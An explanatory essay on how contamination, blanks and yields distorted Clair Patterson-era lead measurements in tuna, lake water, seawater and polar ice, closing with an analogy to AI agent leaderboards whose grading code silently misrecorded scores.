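Burnett's samples show how a control element can distinguish surface dirt from a real difference. Rinsing a piece of kelp with pure water reduced its lead from 150 to 20 nanograms per gram, while its barium rose from 870 to 1,150, a rise Burnett attributed to the loss of excess water and salts. Since the barium stayed in the kelp, most of the lead had probably been in particles stuck to the surface. In the two mussel samples, lead differed by more than a factor of two and barium by only about a third.

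The control can also be contaminated. Burnett and his colleagues used barium as a control, but when they measured it in the muscle of abalone, a large sea snail, different pieces gave anything from 2 to 47 nanograms per gram. Calcium and strontium, which served as a check on the barium, varied by less than 10 percent in the same pieces, so the muscle itself was unlikely to be that uneven. The group traced some of the barium to paint flakes that fell from the balance into the samples during weighing. More came from the lid and walls of a beaker, and an insulator inside the mass spectrometer was 4 percent barium. They put a shield in the balance and replaced the insulator.

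### Correcting for one nanogram of lead

Even carefully dissected muscle picks up some lead during the analysis. In Patterson and Settle's worked example, where 1.00 nanogram of sample lead gives a reading of 1.87 and plain subtraction of the contamination leaves 0.46, the added lead enters in four places:

| Step | Lead added (ng) |
|---|---|
| Dissolving the muscle and passing it through a resin column | 0.8 |
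| First extraction with solvent | 0.32 |
| Second extraction with solvent | about 0.3 |
| Evaporation and loading into the instrument | 0.01 |

Most of the lead in the first extraction comes from two reagents, ammonium citrate (0.15 nanograms) and potassium cyanide (0.13). Each extraction passes on only 90 percent of the lead, partly because a film of liquid clings to the glassware, and the example includes one further 90 percent yield before the final loading step. If *S* is the amount of lead in the sample, and both extractions add 0.3 nanograms, the whole calculation reduces to

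reading = 0.729 × S + 1.106

The 0.729 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, the fraction of the sample's lead that reaches the instrument. The procedure adds 1.41 nanograms in total, but only 1.106 of that survives. With 1.00 nanogram in the sample, the reading is 1.835. The analyst can recover the true value by working backwards:

1. Subtract 0.01 and divide by 0.9, which gives 2.028.
2. Subtract 0.3 and divide by 0.9, which gives 1.920.
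3. Subtract 0.3 and divide by 0.9, which gives 1.800.
4. Subtract 0.8, which gives 1.000.

A shorter way to correct the result is to run a blank through the entire procedure, with the same losses. The blank would read 1.106. Subtracting this from 1.835 leaves 0.729, and dividing by the overall yield, which is also 0.729, gives 1.00 again. The analyst therefore doesn't need separate figures for every source, provided that the blank and the overall yield are accurate and stable.

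Plain subtraction would give a negative answer for any sample with less than about 0.42 nanograms of lead. A gram of fresh albacore has only 0.3 nanograms, so an analyst could conclude that it contained none.

The published figures contain a small inconsistency. Patterson and Settle's printed formula gives a reading of 1.84, not 1.87, because it rounds the extraction blanks to 0.3. Using 0.32 for both extractions gives 1.87. Their 0.46 comes from subtracting the rounded total of 1.41 from the unrounded reading of 1.87. Using either set of figures consistently gives 0.42 or 0.43, so plain subtraction performs slightly worse than they reported. Putting 1.87 into the backward calculation with blanks of 0.3 gives 1.05 nanograms, so a difference of 0.02 in each blank produces a 5 percent error.

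Errors in the yields matter even more. If each of the three yields were really 85 percent but the analyst assumed 90, the backward calculation would give 0.66 instead of 1.00. Burnett measured yields by adding one isotope to the sample at the start and another after the step he wanted to check. If he had added equal amounts and then found 90 units of the first for every 100 of the second, the yield would have been 90 percent. His extractions generally yielded 90 to 95 percent.

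Isotope dilution reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the analyst in the worked example mixed in a spike at the start, the later contamination would count for more and the uncorrected result would be 2.52 nanograms. Subtracting 1.41 would give 1.11, an error of 11 percent instead of more than half. The analyst would still need the yields to get exactly 1.00.

These corrections also depend on a predictable blank. Burnett analysed five grams of tuna muscle that another member of the laboratory had already measured and that should have contained about 2 nanograms of lead. He found 4 nanograms in total. The blank he ran alongside it contained 2.5, but he had expected 1.5 from earlier measurements. Depending on which blank he subtracted, his result for the muscle was 1.5 or 2.5 nanograms, which is 0.3 or 0.5 per gram. Burnett concluded that results at this level could be wrong by as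 much as 50 percent.

Caltech's 0.3 nanograms per gram was thus fairly uncertain, but even a 50 percent error would make little difference to a comparison with 400. Burnett's result agreed with the earlier measurement, but he had used the same laboratory and method, so the agreement could not rule out an error common to both.

### What agreement between laboratories can show

The National Bureau of Standards made a reference material from tuna so that different laboratories could analyse the same thing. The fish came from the same place and time as tuna that Caltech had dissected. A commercial cannery supplied the fillets, and a food processor freeze-dried, ground and mixed them. Caltech measured 400 nanograms of lead per gram of the dry powder, equivalent to 120 nanograms per gram of fresh muscle, which was about 400 times the level in muscle from the clean dissection. The powder had been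 in plastic bags, away from soldered seams, so Patterson and Settle blamed the seals, alloys and coatings in the processor's machinery.

Eleven university laboratories received the powder as part of an international study of heavy metals in the ocean. Most analysts reported no value for lead. A few reported values that were too high, and a few said the level was below 500 nanograms per gram, the lowest they could measure.

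The answer "below 500" was correct, but the laboratories that gave it would have given the same answer for powder made from cleanly dissected muscle, which would have contained about 1 nanogram of lead per gram when dry. Their agreement with each other and with Caltech was therefore no evidence of whether the powder contained that little lead or more.

Laboratories can also agree because they make the same mistake. Needleman (1998) wrote in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that lead in reagents, instruments and laboratory air had raised other researchers' baseline measurements. If ten laboratories buy similar acids and work in cities where cars burn leaded petrol, averaging their results will not remove the contamination they share. Agreement is more convincing when laboratories use different methods and materials, because the same error is then less likely to affect them all.

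Burnett's thesis includes another comparison, from a 1976 report on pollution off southern California. Caltech prepared reference samples of kelp and abalone and measured them by isotope dilution. Two other laboratories, listed as Martin and Betzer, then analysed them by atomic absorption.

| Reference sample | Caltech (ng/g) | Martin (ng/g) | Betzer (ng/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp, Cortes Banks | 48 | 54 | 90 |
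| Kelp, Abalone Cove | 55 | 49 | 150 |
| Abalone, Cortes Banks | 6.2 | 3 | below 3 |
| Abalone, Abalone Cove | 9.1 | 3 | no result |

Martin's results for kelp were within about 13 percent of Caltech's, but Betzer's were two to three times as high. For abalone, which contained much less lead, the outside results were too low. Contamination alone would have made them too high. The error could have come from subtracting too large a blank, as in the tuna calculation, or from using a method that was not sensitive enough. The 1976 report favoured the second explanation and suggested concentrating the lead before measuring it.

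All the outside results were much closer to Caltech's than the fisheries laboratory's 400 was to 0.3. One likely reason is that Caltech had already collected, dissected and packaged the samples. A reference material can only test what happens after it reaches the laboratory, so an analyst could measure the kelp correctly and still add hundreds of nanograms of lead to a fish while skinning it.

### The dispute with the government food laboratory

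In December 1979 Patterson wrote to Jere Goyan, the federal commissioner of food and drugs, that "your headquarters laboratory cannot correctly analyze for lead in tuna fish muscle". He argued that the laboratory's blanks were too high for accurate work below one part per million, or 1,000 nanograms per gram. This would have been a serious limitation for a food regulator, because Settle and Patterson put the average lead level in the American diet at 0.2 parts per million, a fifth of that threshold.

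The headquarters laboratory that Patterson criticised almost certainly belonged to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although Tilton, apparently by mistake, places both the laboratory and the commissioner in the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). UCSF's *Former Pharmacy Dean and Head of FDA, Jere Goyan, Has Died* (2007) says that Goyan led the FDA from October 1979 to January 1981. Tilton also describes Mark Novitch, to whom Patterson wrote in 1982, as the EPA's deputy commissioner, but FDA's *Arthur Hayes* lists Novitch as deputy commissioner of the FDA from 1979 to 1985.

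When asked whether other laboratories agreed with his results, Patterson replied that majority vote does not decide scientific matters. The tuna reference material supports him, since most of the other laboratories could not measure the lead in it. But his reply gave an outsider no reason to prefer Caltech's number. The split sample, the steady barium and the measured blanks were better reasons, because other chemists could examine them without taking his word.

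The correspondence led to a symposium in Washington in October 1981 on measuring lead in food below one part per million. Patterson made three recommendations there:

1. Government analysts should use the mass spectrometers at the National Bureau of Standards to measure lead.
2. The agency should equip its field laboratories better.
3. Its staff should have more contact with academic laboratories.

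Access to mass spectrometers would have given the agency a more accurate method to compare with its own, but it would not have prevented contamination during sample preparation, which had caused most of the error in the fisheries laboratory's tuna measurements. Better equipment in the field laboratories and advice from people who already worked in clean rooms were more likely to reduce that contamination.

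Tilton writes that officials seem to have taken the recommendations seriously. In January 1982, three months after the symposium, Patterson told Novitch that he believed the headquarters laboratory now met his standards. Tilton reports no blank measurements from before or after the change, so the main evidence of improvement is the opinion of Patterson, who was the laboratory's chief critic and had little reason to flatter it. Lead solder had disappeared from American food containers by 1993, and Tilton credits Patterson with influencing the decision to remove it.

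## Lake water, polar snow and the search for a natural baseline

A trace of skin can ruin a tuna sample at the first cut, and water can pick up lead as someone fills the bottle. Patterson and Settle, in the National Bureau of Standards volume, cite a survey by Bradford and colleagues of some 170 lakes in California's High Sierra. The team collected water by bucket from a helicopter and found an average of 0.3 nanograms of lead per gram. This was the most reliable figure available, since earlier analyses of similar water had found considerably more. Caltech researchers then measured streams in the same region and found 0.015 nanograms per gram, a twentieth as much.

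The Caltech collectors carried acid-cleaned Teflon bottles inside three sealed plastic bags. They wore plastic gloves and pointed the mouth of the bottle upstream, so that the water reached it before it reached them. The helicopter burned leaded fuel, and Patterson and Settle estimated how much of that lead fell into the bucket:

1. The helicopter used about 114 litres of fuel an hour, with 0.79 grams of lead in each litre, so it emitted about 1.5 grams of lead a minute.
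2. It hovered for several minutes at each lake and blew about 3 grams of lead onto the water.
3. About 3,000 nanograms of this, or one part in a million, ended up in the 3.8 litres of an average sample.
4. At the concentration Caltech found, 3.8 litres would naturally hold only 57 nanograms.

The published figures are inconsistent. Patterson and Settle state that Bradford's average sample contained 1,710 nanograms of lead, which works out at 0.45 nanograms per gram, but an average of 0.3 would give 1,140 nanograms. The excess is therefore either about 1,650 or about 1,080 nanograms, and the estimated 3,000 is two to three times the amount needed. The calculation shows only that the helicopter could have supplied all the extra lead.

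The two groups also sampled different kinds of water, so some of the difference may have been real. Patterson and Settle found 0.59 nanograms of lead per gram in the region's snowpack, and a lake that collects snow directly could hold more lead than a stream whose water has passed through soil. Sampling one lake twice, from the helicopter and from the shore, would have been a better test.

### Control elements in water and snow

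Both groups also measured potassium, calcium and strontium. Leaded exhaust contains plenty of lead but little of these metals, so if the helicopter caused the discrepancy, the groups should disagree only on lead. Patterson and Settle reported this pattern. It is weaker evidence than the steady barium in the tuna, because Bradford's figures for the three metals were either at the limit of what the method could measure or only upper limits, which can agree with almost any lower value.

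In snow, even the measurements of the control elements were unreliable. An earlier study of Sierra snow had found 400 parts per billion of potassium and 500 of calcium, but Caltech researchers measured only 9.7 and 18. Patterson and Settle blamed contamination for part of the difference, but conceded that the earlier samples may have included old, dirty surface snow.

To avoid both problems, the Caltech collectors dug a trench through three metres of snow with an acid-cleaned shovel and piled the waste on the downwind side. They then put on clean plastic parkas and gloves, scraped the upwind wall, and pushed Teflon tubes into the fresh surface. From the isotopes and other elements in the snow, they concluded that 98 percent of its lead came from industry, which would put the natural level at about 0.01 nanograms per gram.

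### Sealing a bottle against the ship

Lead is even scarcer in the deep ocean. Published values for deep water were about 30 nanograms per kilogram, compared with 300 (0.3 nanograms per gram) in the lakes.

In two comparisons published in *Marine Chemistry* in 1974 and 1976, laboratories analysed the same seawater. In the second, investigators analysed samples both in their home laboratories and in one that used isotope dilution. This design is useful because a chemist who gets a high result only in the home laboratory probably has a problem with the room, reagents or instrument there. But analysing shared water, like analysing the reference samples of kelp, cannot show whether lead entered during collection.

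Patterson and Settle suspected that the figure of 30 was more than ten times too high for that reason. Even a clean sampler had to pass through the dirty water around the research ship on its way down. They described a new one that would stay sealed until it was deep enough:

1. The sample chamber is a pleated Teflon bag, squeezed flat so that it holds no water at the start. A bath of very pure water covers its entry port.
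2. At the chosen depth, a trigger pulls back the bath's cover and breaks the membrane that holds the pure water in.
3. The sampler keeps sinking, so the pure water washes away and the port always meets water that the equipment has not touched.
4. A second trigger expands the bag, which draws in 5 to 10 litres, and then seals the port.
5. Back on the ship, the chemist adds acid, because some of the lead will have stuck to the walls during the hours it takes to raise the sampler.

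The last step prevents a loss. Without it, the sampler could be perfectly clean and still give a result that was too low.

In *Lead concentrations in the northeast Pacific*, Schaule and Patterson reported 34 samples collected with a protected sampler. Their results were less than a tenth of earlier values for the open ocean and fell to about 1 nanogram per kilogram in the deepest water. Their figures in *Lead depth profiles*, a data page from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, convert to about 14 nanograms per kilogram at 400 metres, 4.5 at 1,000 metres and 1.1 at 4,000 metres. Random contamination would probably have scattered the values, so the fairly smooth decline is some evidence that the samples were clean. A decline with depth also makes sense if much of the lead is recent and comes from the air.

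Samplers still contaminate seawater samples. BCO-DMO, a repository for oceanographic data, holds one set of lead measurements that the contributors flagged as untrustworthy. They believed the sampler was shedding lead, which washed out slowly during the cruise but never completely. Most concentrations at one station were also far higher than those at a nearby station. A blank run at the end of that cruise would have understated the contamination at the beginning.

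### "Natural" and "typical" lead

Patterson's work on the oceans led him to ask how much lead occurred naturally in the environment. In 1962 he and the oceanographer Tsaihwa Chow calculated that people were dispersing about 80 times as much lead each year as settled into ocean sediments. They called the calculation provisional because many of the data were scarce or imprecise.

In a 1965 article, "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man", Patterson applied the same reasoning to the human body. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October of that year, distinguishes the *natural* level, which people would have had before the large-scale production of lead, from the *typical* level in people today. Doctors had measured the typical level and tended to assume that it was natural and therefore safe. The summary compares the lead a person would absorb each day in the two situations:

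| Source | Natural (micrograms per day) | Typical in 1965 (micrograms per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Tobacco, 30 cigarettes | none | 10 |

For a non-smoker in a city, the totals are about 1 and 31 micrograms. The average American had about 0.25 parts per million of lead in the blood, and the recognised threshold for poisoning was 0.5 to 0.8. A person at 0.25 looked ordinary compared with other Americans but was within a factor of two or three of being poisoned. Patterson thought the natural level might be a hundred times lower than that average.

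Most experts believed that industry had no more than doubled the lead in people's surroundings. According to Tilton, Patterson argued that this belief rested on bad analyses of prehistoric samples, where much of the reported lead came from the laboratory. An analyst who underestimated this contamination would find lead in an ancient sample, conclude that people had always lived with it, and see little reason to worry about modern levels.

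### Robert Kehoe's case

Robert Kehoe, a leading authority on industrial poisoning, said Patterson was more of a zealot than a scientist. Kehoe had long been the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive for petrol, and industry had paid for much of the research at the University of Cincinnati laboratory he directed. His sponsors therefore had a strong interest in his conclusions, though that doesn't show he was wrong.

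Kehoe had been measuring lead in people for more than thirty years. He found it even in Mexican villagers who lived far from industry, which suggested that some lead in the body was normal. When volunteers swallowed measured doses, they excreted most of the lead. Workers generally developed recognisable poisoning only when their blood lead was well above ordinary levels. He concluded that the body could cope with a certain amount, and that the public was safely below the harmful threshold.

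Another toxicologist, who called Patterson's conclusions "rabble rousing", had just returned from a World Health Organization conference. At the conference, fifteen nations had agreed that the environment's contribution to lead in blood and urine had not changed significantly in two decades.

In 1965 Patterson had no direct measurement of lead in an uncontaminated person. He inferred the natural level from how related metals, such as calcium, strontium and barium, were distributed between people and their surroundings. Kehoe could reasonably ask for better evidence. Even if Patterson was right about the increase, that did not show it was harmful. Whether it was harmful depended on what lead does to the body at low doses, which geochemistry could not determine.

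But Kehoe's evidence could not establish a natural level either. His villagers lived in the twentieth century, and the laboratory that analysed their samples might have added lead of its own. The fifteen nations' agreement had a similar weakness, because lead in blood could have stayed constant for twenty years at a hundred times its natural level, and a laboratory with a large, steady blank would also have reported no change.

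Patterson eventually tested his estimate on people who had lived before modern industry. In 1979 he and his colleagues published measurements of lead, barium and calcium in 1,600-year-old skeletons from Peru. Modern people had 700 to 1,200 times as much lead, but about the same amount of barium. Any lead the buried bones had absorbed from soil would have made the increase look smaller. The similar barium levels also suggested that contamination was limited, because soil would probably have added barium too. The skeletons supported Patterson's estimate of how much lead levels had risen, but they didn't settle Kehoe's question of how much lead a person can tolerate.

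The dispute lasted about two decades, and policy began to shift before it ended. In July 1966, after Patterson had written to him twice, California's governor signed a bill requiring the state to set air-quality standards. A 1971 National Research Council report largely ignored Patterson's work, and critics complained that its panel included too many industrial scientists. In December 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency nevertheless announced that it would cut the lead in petrol by 60 to 65 percent in stages.

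### A first attempt in Greenland

Polar ice offered a more direct record of the natural level, because each year's snow buries the last. Patterson's first results from it were poor, as he and the Japanese chemist Masayo Murozumi acknowledged. Their paper, *Concentration of Common Lead in Greenland Snow*, describes snow from Camp Century, an American base. They collected a hundred gallons from each of seven points, spaced about ten years apart in age.

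They expected natural lead to be about 0.1 nanograms per kilogram, too little for their method to detect. Instead they found 50 to 150 nanograms per kilogram in snow from 1904 to 1944, about 300 in snow from 1954, and two values for 1964, 700 and 2,500.

The higher 1964 value came from a site six miles from the base. The collectors had driven there in a petrol vehicle and towed the samples back through its exhaust, which released about a million times as much lead as the samples contained. They had walked to the other site, three miles away. The difference could have been real variation in the snow, but Murozumi and Patterson did not rule out the vehicle as the cause. Petrol vehicles had also been running at the base since 1954, which is when the lead appeared to rise. The high values in older snow could have come from badly cleaned plastic melting drums.

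Isotopes could not easily resolve this. The ratio of lead-206 to lead-207 in the Greenland snow was 1.177, between the ratios for petrol sold on the American west coast (1.145) and east coast (1.186). The lead could therefore have drifted from petrol burned in American cities, but it could equally have come from a vehicle at the base that burned similar fuel.

They proposed repeating the work with coated steel melting pots at sites far from the base. The full study, *Chemical Concentrations of Pollutant Lead Aerosols, Terrestrial Dusts, and Sea Salts* (Chow, Patterson and Murozumi, 1969), also measured the common elements in the ice. Simple mixtures of sea salt and dust could explain these elements, so the group could predict how much natural lead the snow should contain.

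*Ancient Arctic Ice Does Not Contain Large Excesses of Natural Lead*, a doctoral thesis from Patterson's laboratory (Ng, 1982), describes a rise in lead from less than 1 nanogram per kilogram in ice about 2,800 years old to 11 by about 1750 and 210 in the snow of 1964–65. Salt and dust had not risen with the lead, and could account for only one three-hundredth of the modern amount. Ng's value for the 1964–65 snow was less than a third of even the lower 1964 result from Camp Century. The sites were different, but the comparison suggests that Patterson and Murozumi had been right to distrust their first samples.

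### A rival baseline

Other groups soon reported much more lead in old Greenland ice. Cragin and colleagues found an average of 70 nanograms per kilogram between about 1200 and 1910, and Herron and colleagues found 45. Neither saw any increase before 1910. They concluded that most of this lead was natural and suggested volcanoes as a source.

As with the tuna, contamination would have made the increase in lead look smaller. If every sample had picked up 45 nanograms per kilogram, a rise from 1 to 210 would have looked less than six-fold. Natural sources would also have had to account for the false baseline. Ng estimated that volcanoes released about 1,500 tons of lead a year worldwide, compared with roughly 400,000 tons from industry.

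To settle the matter, Ng analysed ice cores from an archive directed by Chester Langway, who had worked on both rival studies and helped to choose the samples. The cores had been stored for about fifteen years and were filthy on the outside. Ng first tried the rival group's method, washing the surface with solvent and water, and found 108 nanograms of lead per kilogram of meltwater. Rinsing with methanol cracked the ice and probably carried lead inwards.

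The method that worked was to chisel away the ice in layers about four millimetres thick and analyse each layer separately. Two people did the work, with fresh gloves, sheets and tools for every layer. This is the profile for a section of Greenland core about 5,500 years old:

| Distance from centre (cm) | Lead (ng/kg) | Potassium (µg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3–3.9 | 800,000 | 370 |
| 3.9–3.5 | 9,500 | 30 |
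| 3.5–3.4 | 540 | 13 |
| 3.4–3.0 | 16 | 5 |
| 3.0–2.7 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| 2.7–2.2 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 2.2–0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If contamination had stopped partway in, the inner layers would all have given the same value. Potassium came close to levelling off, but lead kept falling to the centre, so some contamination had probably penetrated the whole core. Ng therefore treated 1.6 nanograms per kilogram as an upper limit on the ice's original lead content, which could not have been as high as 45.

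Ng made a blank by freezing very pure water into the shape of a core and chiselling it in the same way. Removing a layer added about 250 picograms of lead. For a sample from the centre, the whole procedure added about 160 picograms, compared with about 400 from the ice itself. But the artificial core had not been drilled out of a glacier or stored for fifteen years, so this kind of blank could measure only the lead that Ng's own work added. The profile through the real core showed the contamination from drilling and storage.

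A low result can also mean that the method missed some of the lead, since isotope dilution measures only lead that mixes with the spike. Ng checked this by dissolving parts of three samples completely in stronger acids. One gave 59 nanograms per kilogram instead of 57, and another gave 10 instead of 9, so the method had missed little lead.

Ng's result also answered an objection to the 1969 study. The oldest ice in that study came from near the edge of the ice sheet, where melting and flow might have disturbed the layers, and Langway's group had dismissed its low value as an anomaly. The Camp Century cores came from farther inland and gave a similarly low limit. Both results came from Patterson's laboratory, but any shared contamination would have raised the values, not lowered them.

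### The Antarctic increase shrinks

Patterson's group had also collected snow in Antarctica in the 1960s, some of it from a sloping tunnel they dug to 44 metres below the surface. They reported about 15 nanograms of lead per kilogram in recent snow and less than a tenth of that in snow several centuries old. In 1981, *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice* again put the increase at ten-fold or more. Ng's best Antarctic core had an upper limit of 1.4 nanograms per kilogram at its centre, about a tenth of the group's earlier figure for recent snow.

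The French glaciologist Claude Boutron disagreed. He and Claude Lorius had found about 26 nanograms of lead per kilogram of Antarctic snow from 1914 to 1974, with no increase, and thought the lead was natural. Boutron then spent six months at Caltech working with Patterson. They analysed snow cores from the last two centuries, which Boutron's team had collected with a hand-turned plastic drill, and a block of prehistoric ice.

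In *The occurrence of lead in Antarctic recent snow*, Boutron and Patterson (1983) reported 16 to 200 nanograms of lead per kilogram on the outside of the snow cores but only 1 to 5 inside. The prehistoric ice contained about 1.7. They concluded that lead in Antarctic snow could not have increased more than two- to three-fold, and that contamination had made most earlier Antarctic data too high.

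Both men's earlier figures were therefore wrong. The ancient value had barely changed since 1981, so nearly all of the revision came from the modern snow value, which fell from 15 to between 1 and 5. In the Greenland dispute, contamination of old ice had hidden the effect of industry, but in Antarctica excess lead in the modern samples had exaggerated it, which favoured Patterson's own argument. Part of the 15 may have come from a nearby research station rather than from contamination during sampling, but the figure would still have been a poor measure of the whole continent.

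The 1983 estimate was also superseded. In 1987, Boutron and Patterson published *Relative levels of natural and anthropogenic lead in recent Antarctic snow*, an analysis of large blocks of snow from near the South Pole and from a 433-kilometre line running inland from the coast. Lead levels varied from place to place, mainly because of emissions from two research stations. Away from these influences, they put modern snow at about 2 nanograms per kilogram, five times the natural level over most of the last 10,000 years or so. They estimated that natural level at about 0.4, a quarter of the value for the prehistoric block. In 1983 they had estimated that prehistoric ice held about 1 nanogram per kilogram more natural lead than dust could explain, and suggested that an unknown source might supply whatever part of this did not come from volcanoes or sea spray. If the total was only about 0.4,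 typical ice of this period could not have contained an excess that large.

*L'archivage des activités humaines par les neiges et glaces polaires*, a later review by Boutron, Rosman and colleagues (2004), raised the figure again, putting the peak in the 1980s at about 20 times the natural level. The review draws partly on evidence from a pit that British researchers dug 200 kilometres from the nearest station.

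| Source | Reported increase in Antarctic lead |
|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, 1969 | more than 10-fold |
| *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice*, 1981 | at least 10-fold |
| Boutron and Patterson, 1983 | at most 2- to 3-fold |
| Boutron and Patterson, 1987 | about 5-fold |
| Boutron and colleagues, 2004 | about 20-fold at the peak |

These five figures cover different places and years, so they don't measure the same quantity. Still, the ratio is clearly sensitive to small errors in the ancient ice measurement. When the natural level is 0.4 nanograms per kilogram, a measurement that is 0.4 too high halves the apparent increase.

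Isotopes gave a check that did not depend on this ratio. *Anthropogenic lead isotopes in Antarctica* compared lead in surface snow with lead in dust from Antarctic ice about 7,500 years old. Their isotope ratios differed, which showed that even snow with only 2.3 nanograms of lead per kilogram contained mostly industrial lead. South America was a likely source. Snow beside two Antarctic bases had a different ratio again, so this time isotopes could help separate local pollution from lead from far away.

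### Which year counts as natural?

Even with perfectly clean samples, researchers have to choose which period to call natural. Boutron and colleagues report that lead in Greenland snow was already about 20 times its natural level by the Industrial Revolution and peaked at about 200 times its natural level in the late 1960s. The same peak would be only a ten-fold increase if the Industrial Revolution were the baseline.

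*Greenland Ice Evidence of Hemispheric Lead Pollution Two Millennia Ago* (Hong, Candelone and colleagues, 1994) found that Greek and Roman mining and smelting had raised the lead in Greenland ice to four times its natural level between about 500 BC and AD 300. Ng had avoided most of this pollution by looking for Greenland ice at least about 3,000 years old.

Lead levels in older ice also varied for natural reasons. Antarctic ice from the coldest periods of the last 240,000 years contains much more lead, mainly because the air carried more dust, while ice from the warm periods between them contains very little. The natural baseline for modern snow is therefore the lead level in a warm period before large-scale smelting. Using ice from the last ice age as the baseline would make today's pollution look smaller than it is.

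## Agent leaderboards changed by their own grading code

Ng could check the rival figures for old Greenland ice because an archive had kept the cores. Some AI leaderboards keep comparable records by publishing the agents' trajectories as well as their scores. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) used such records to recompute parts of two public leaderboards without running any model. Liu found four faults in the code that grades, prices, stores and replays the tests, and each had produced believable numbers.

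One of the leaderboards is HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere created to make agent evaluation more consistent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes running agents through shared code on nine benchmarks, from web navigation to customer service, and plotting accuracy against cost. The other is for τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench"), a customer-service benchmark from Sierra Research. Liu considered both leaderboards carefully maintained, so carelessness is a poor explanation for their faults.

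### Conversations that never reached the grader

HAL includes TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes flight reservations in a database. HAL ran nine models in two harnesses: Tool-Calling, which is specific to this benchmark, and Generalist, HAL's own general-purpose agent. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could reasonably conclude that making an agent general-purpose lowers its accuracy.

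The gap came from the way the conversations ended:

1. The benchmark computes a score only when a conversation formally ends. The agent can end it by calling certain tools, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human. Otherwise it ends when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.
2. The grader then resets the data, carries out the reference solution, and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left.
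3. Generalist runs through its own loop of actions, sends the customer one closing message and exits.
4. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer this message with the stop signal. Unless Generalist has already transferred the customer to a human, the conversation never formally ends and the grader never runs.
5. HAL's records show a score of zero, exactly as if the agent had failed.

The grader gave scores to 98 percent of Tool-Calling's episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task) but only 51 percent of Generalist's. The ungraded episodes stopped after a median of nine actions, far below the step limit, so running out of steps does not explain the missing scores.

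Liu replayed the agents' actions in the benchmark's environment and applied the benchmark's scoring rule to the result. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which closed the 13-point gap between them.

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-3.7-sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| claude-opus-4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
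| deepseek-r1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| deepseek-v3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| gpt-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, but most of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. With 41 episodes and an accuracy near 0.4, the standard error is about 8 points, and no model had more than 82 Generalist episodes. Liu therefore relies on the direction of the change, which is upward for every model. The harnesses also differ in ways that grading cannot correct. For example, Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the prompt, while Generalist has to open a file to read it.

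Many of the recovered passes are weak evidence of ability. Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. An agent passes these tasks whenever it leaves the database unchanged, so one that did nothing would generally pass them too. Liu applied the same rule to both harnesses, so the comparison is fair, but the tie depends largely on these tasks.

The tasks that require a change to the database are more informative. Generalist's accuracy on them rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passing episodes, so HAL had wrongly recorded them as failures.

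Grading every episode also does not correct errors in the answer key. According to HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answers or ambiguous descriptions.

### The graded fraction as a yield

Dividing Generalist's score by the fraction of episodes that reach the grader, as a chemist would divide a measurement by the yield, gives 0.30 / 0.51, or about 0.59. This is much too high compared with Liu's 0.43.

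Division fails because the ungraded episodes were less likely to have passed. About 59 percent of the graded episodes had passed, but only about 27 percent of the ungraded ones passed when Liu graded them. A chemist can divide by the yield because dissolved lead atoms are all equally likely to be lost, but an episode's chance of reaching the grader depended on how the agent ended the conversation, which was evidently related to whether it had succeeded. Publishing the graded fraction would have warned readers, but correcting the score required grading the remaining episodes.

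Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, found a larger loss in a different kind of test. They gave 153 questions with numerical answers to LAMBDA, a multi-agent data-analysis system. LAMBDA normally converses with its user and ends each turn by suggesting next steps, so a program that searches its output for the answer may find no number or too many. When that happened, a wrapper that Zheng and Hsu had written as part of the harness sent up to two follow-up messages, or "nudges", asking for only a single number.

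| | Without nudges | With nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Gradable answers | 55 of 153 (36%) | 149 of 153 (97%) |
| Passes | 25 of 153 (16%) | 70 of 153 (46%) |
| Passes per gradable answer | 45% | 47% |

The pass rate per gradable answer stayed roughly constant, as it should if the nudges only made existing answers readable. But the 94 questions that became gradable only after nudges may have been harder or easier than the 55 that needed none. If they were harder, the nudges could have improved the answers and still produced the same pass rate.

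A more direct test is to look for answers in the output from before the nudges. A language model grader found no answer there in 78 of the 94 rescued cases, a correct answer in eight, and a wrong answer in eight. The nudges added 45 passes, so at most eight of these clearly came from answers LAMBDA had already given. The other 37 or more could have come from answers buried in the earlier text or from work LAMBDA did only after the nudge.

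One of Zheng and Hsu's examples shows both effects. The task was to find the event rate of a Poisson distribution fitted to some data. LAMBDA displayed the first rows and asked which column to use. After a first nudge, it calculated the correct answer, 4.4, but added numbered suggestions that interfered with the program extracting the answer. After a second nudge, it replied with just "4.4". The first nudge had prompted the analysis, so only the second was purely about format.

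Zheng and Hsu think the nudges mainly specified how LAMBDA should present its answer, because repeating the original question in the nudge made almost no difference. That suggests LAMBDA didn't need a reminder of the question, but it doesn't show that LAMBDA had already worked out the answer. A tester could separate the effects of presentation instructions and extra work by blocking all further code execution before sending the nudge. A correct answer would then probably come from earlier work. Liu's correction avoids the problem because replaying old actions gives the agent no extra turn.

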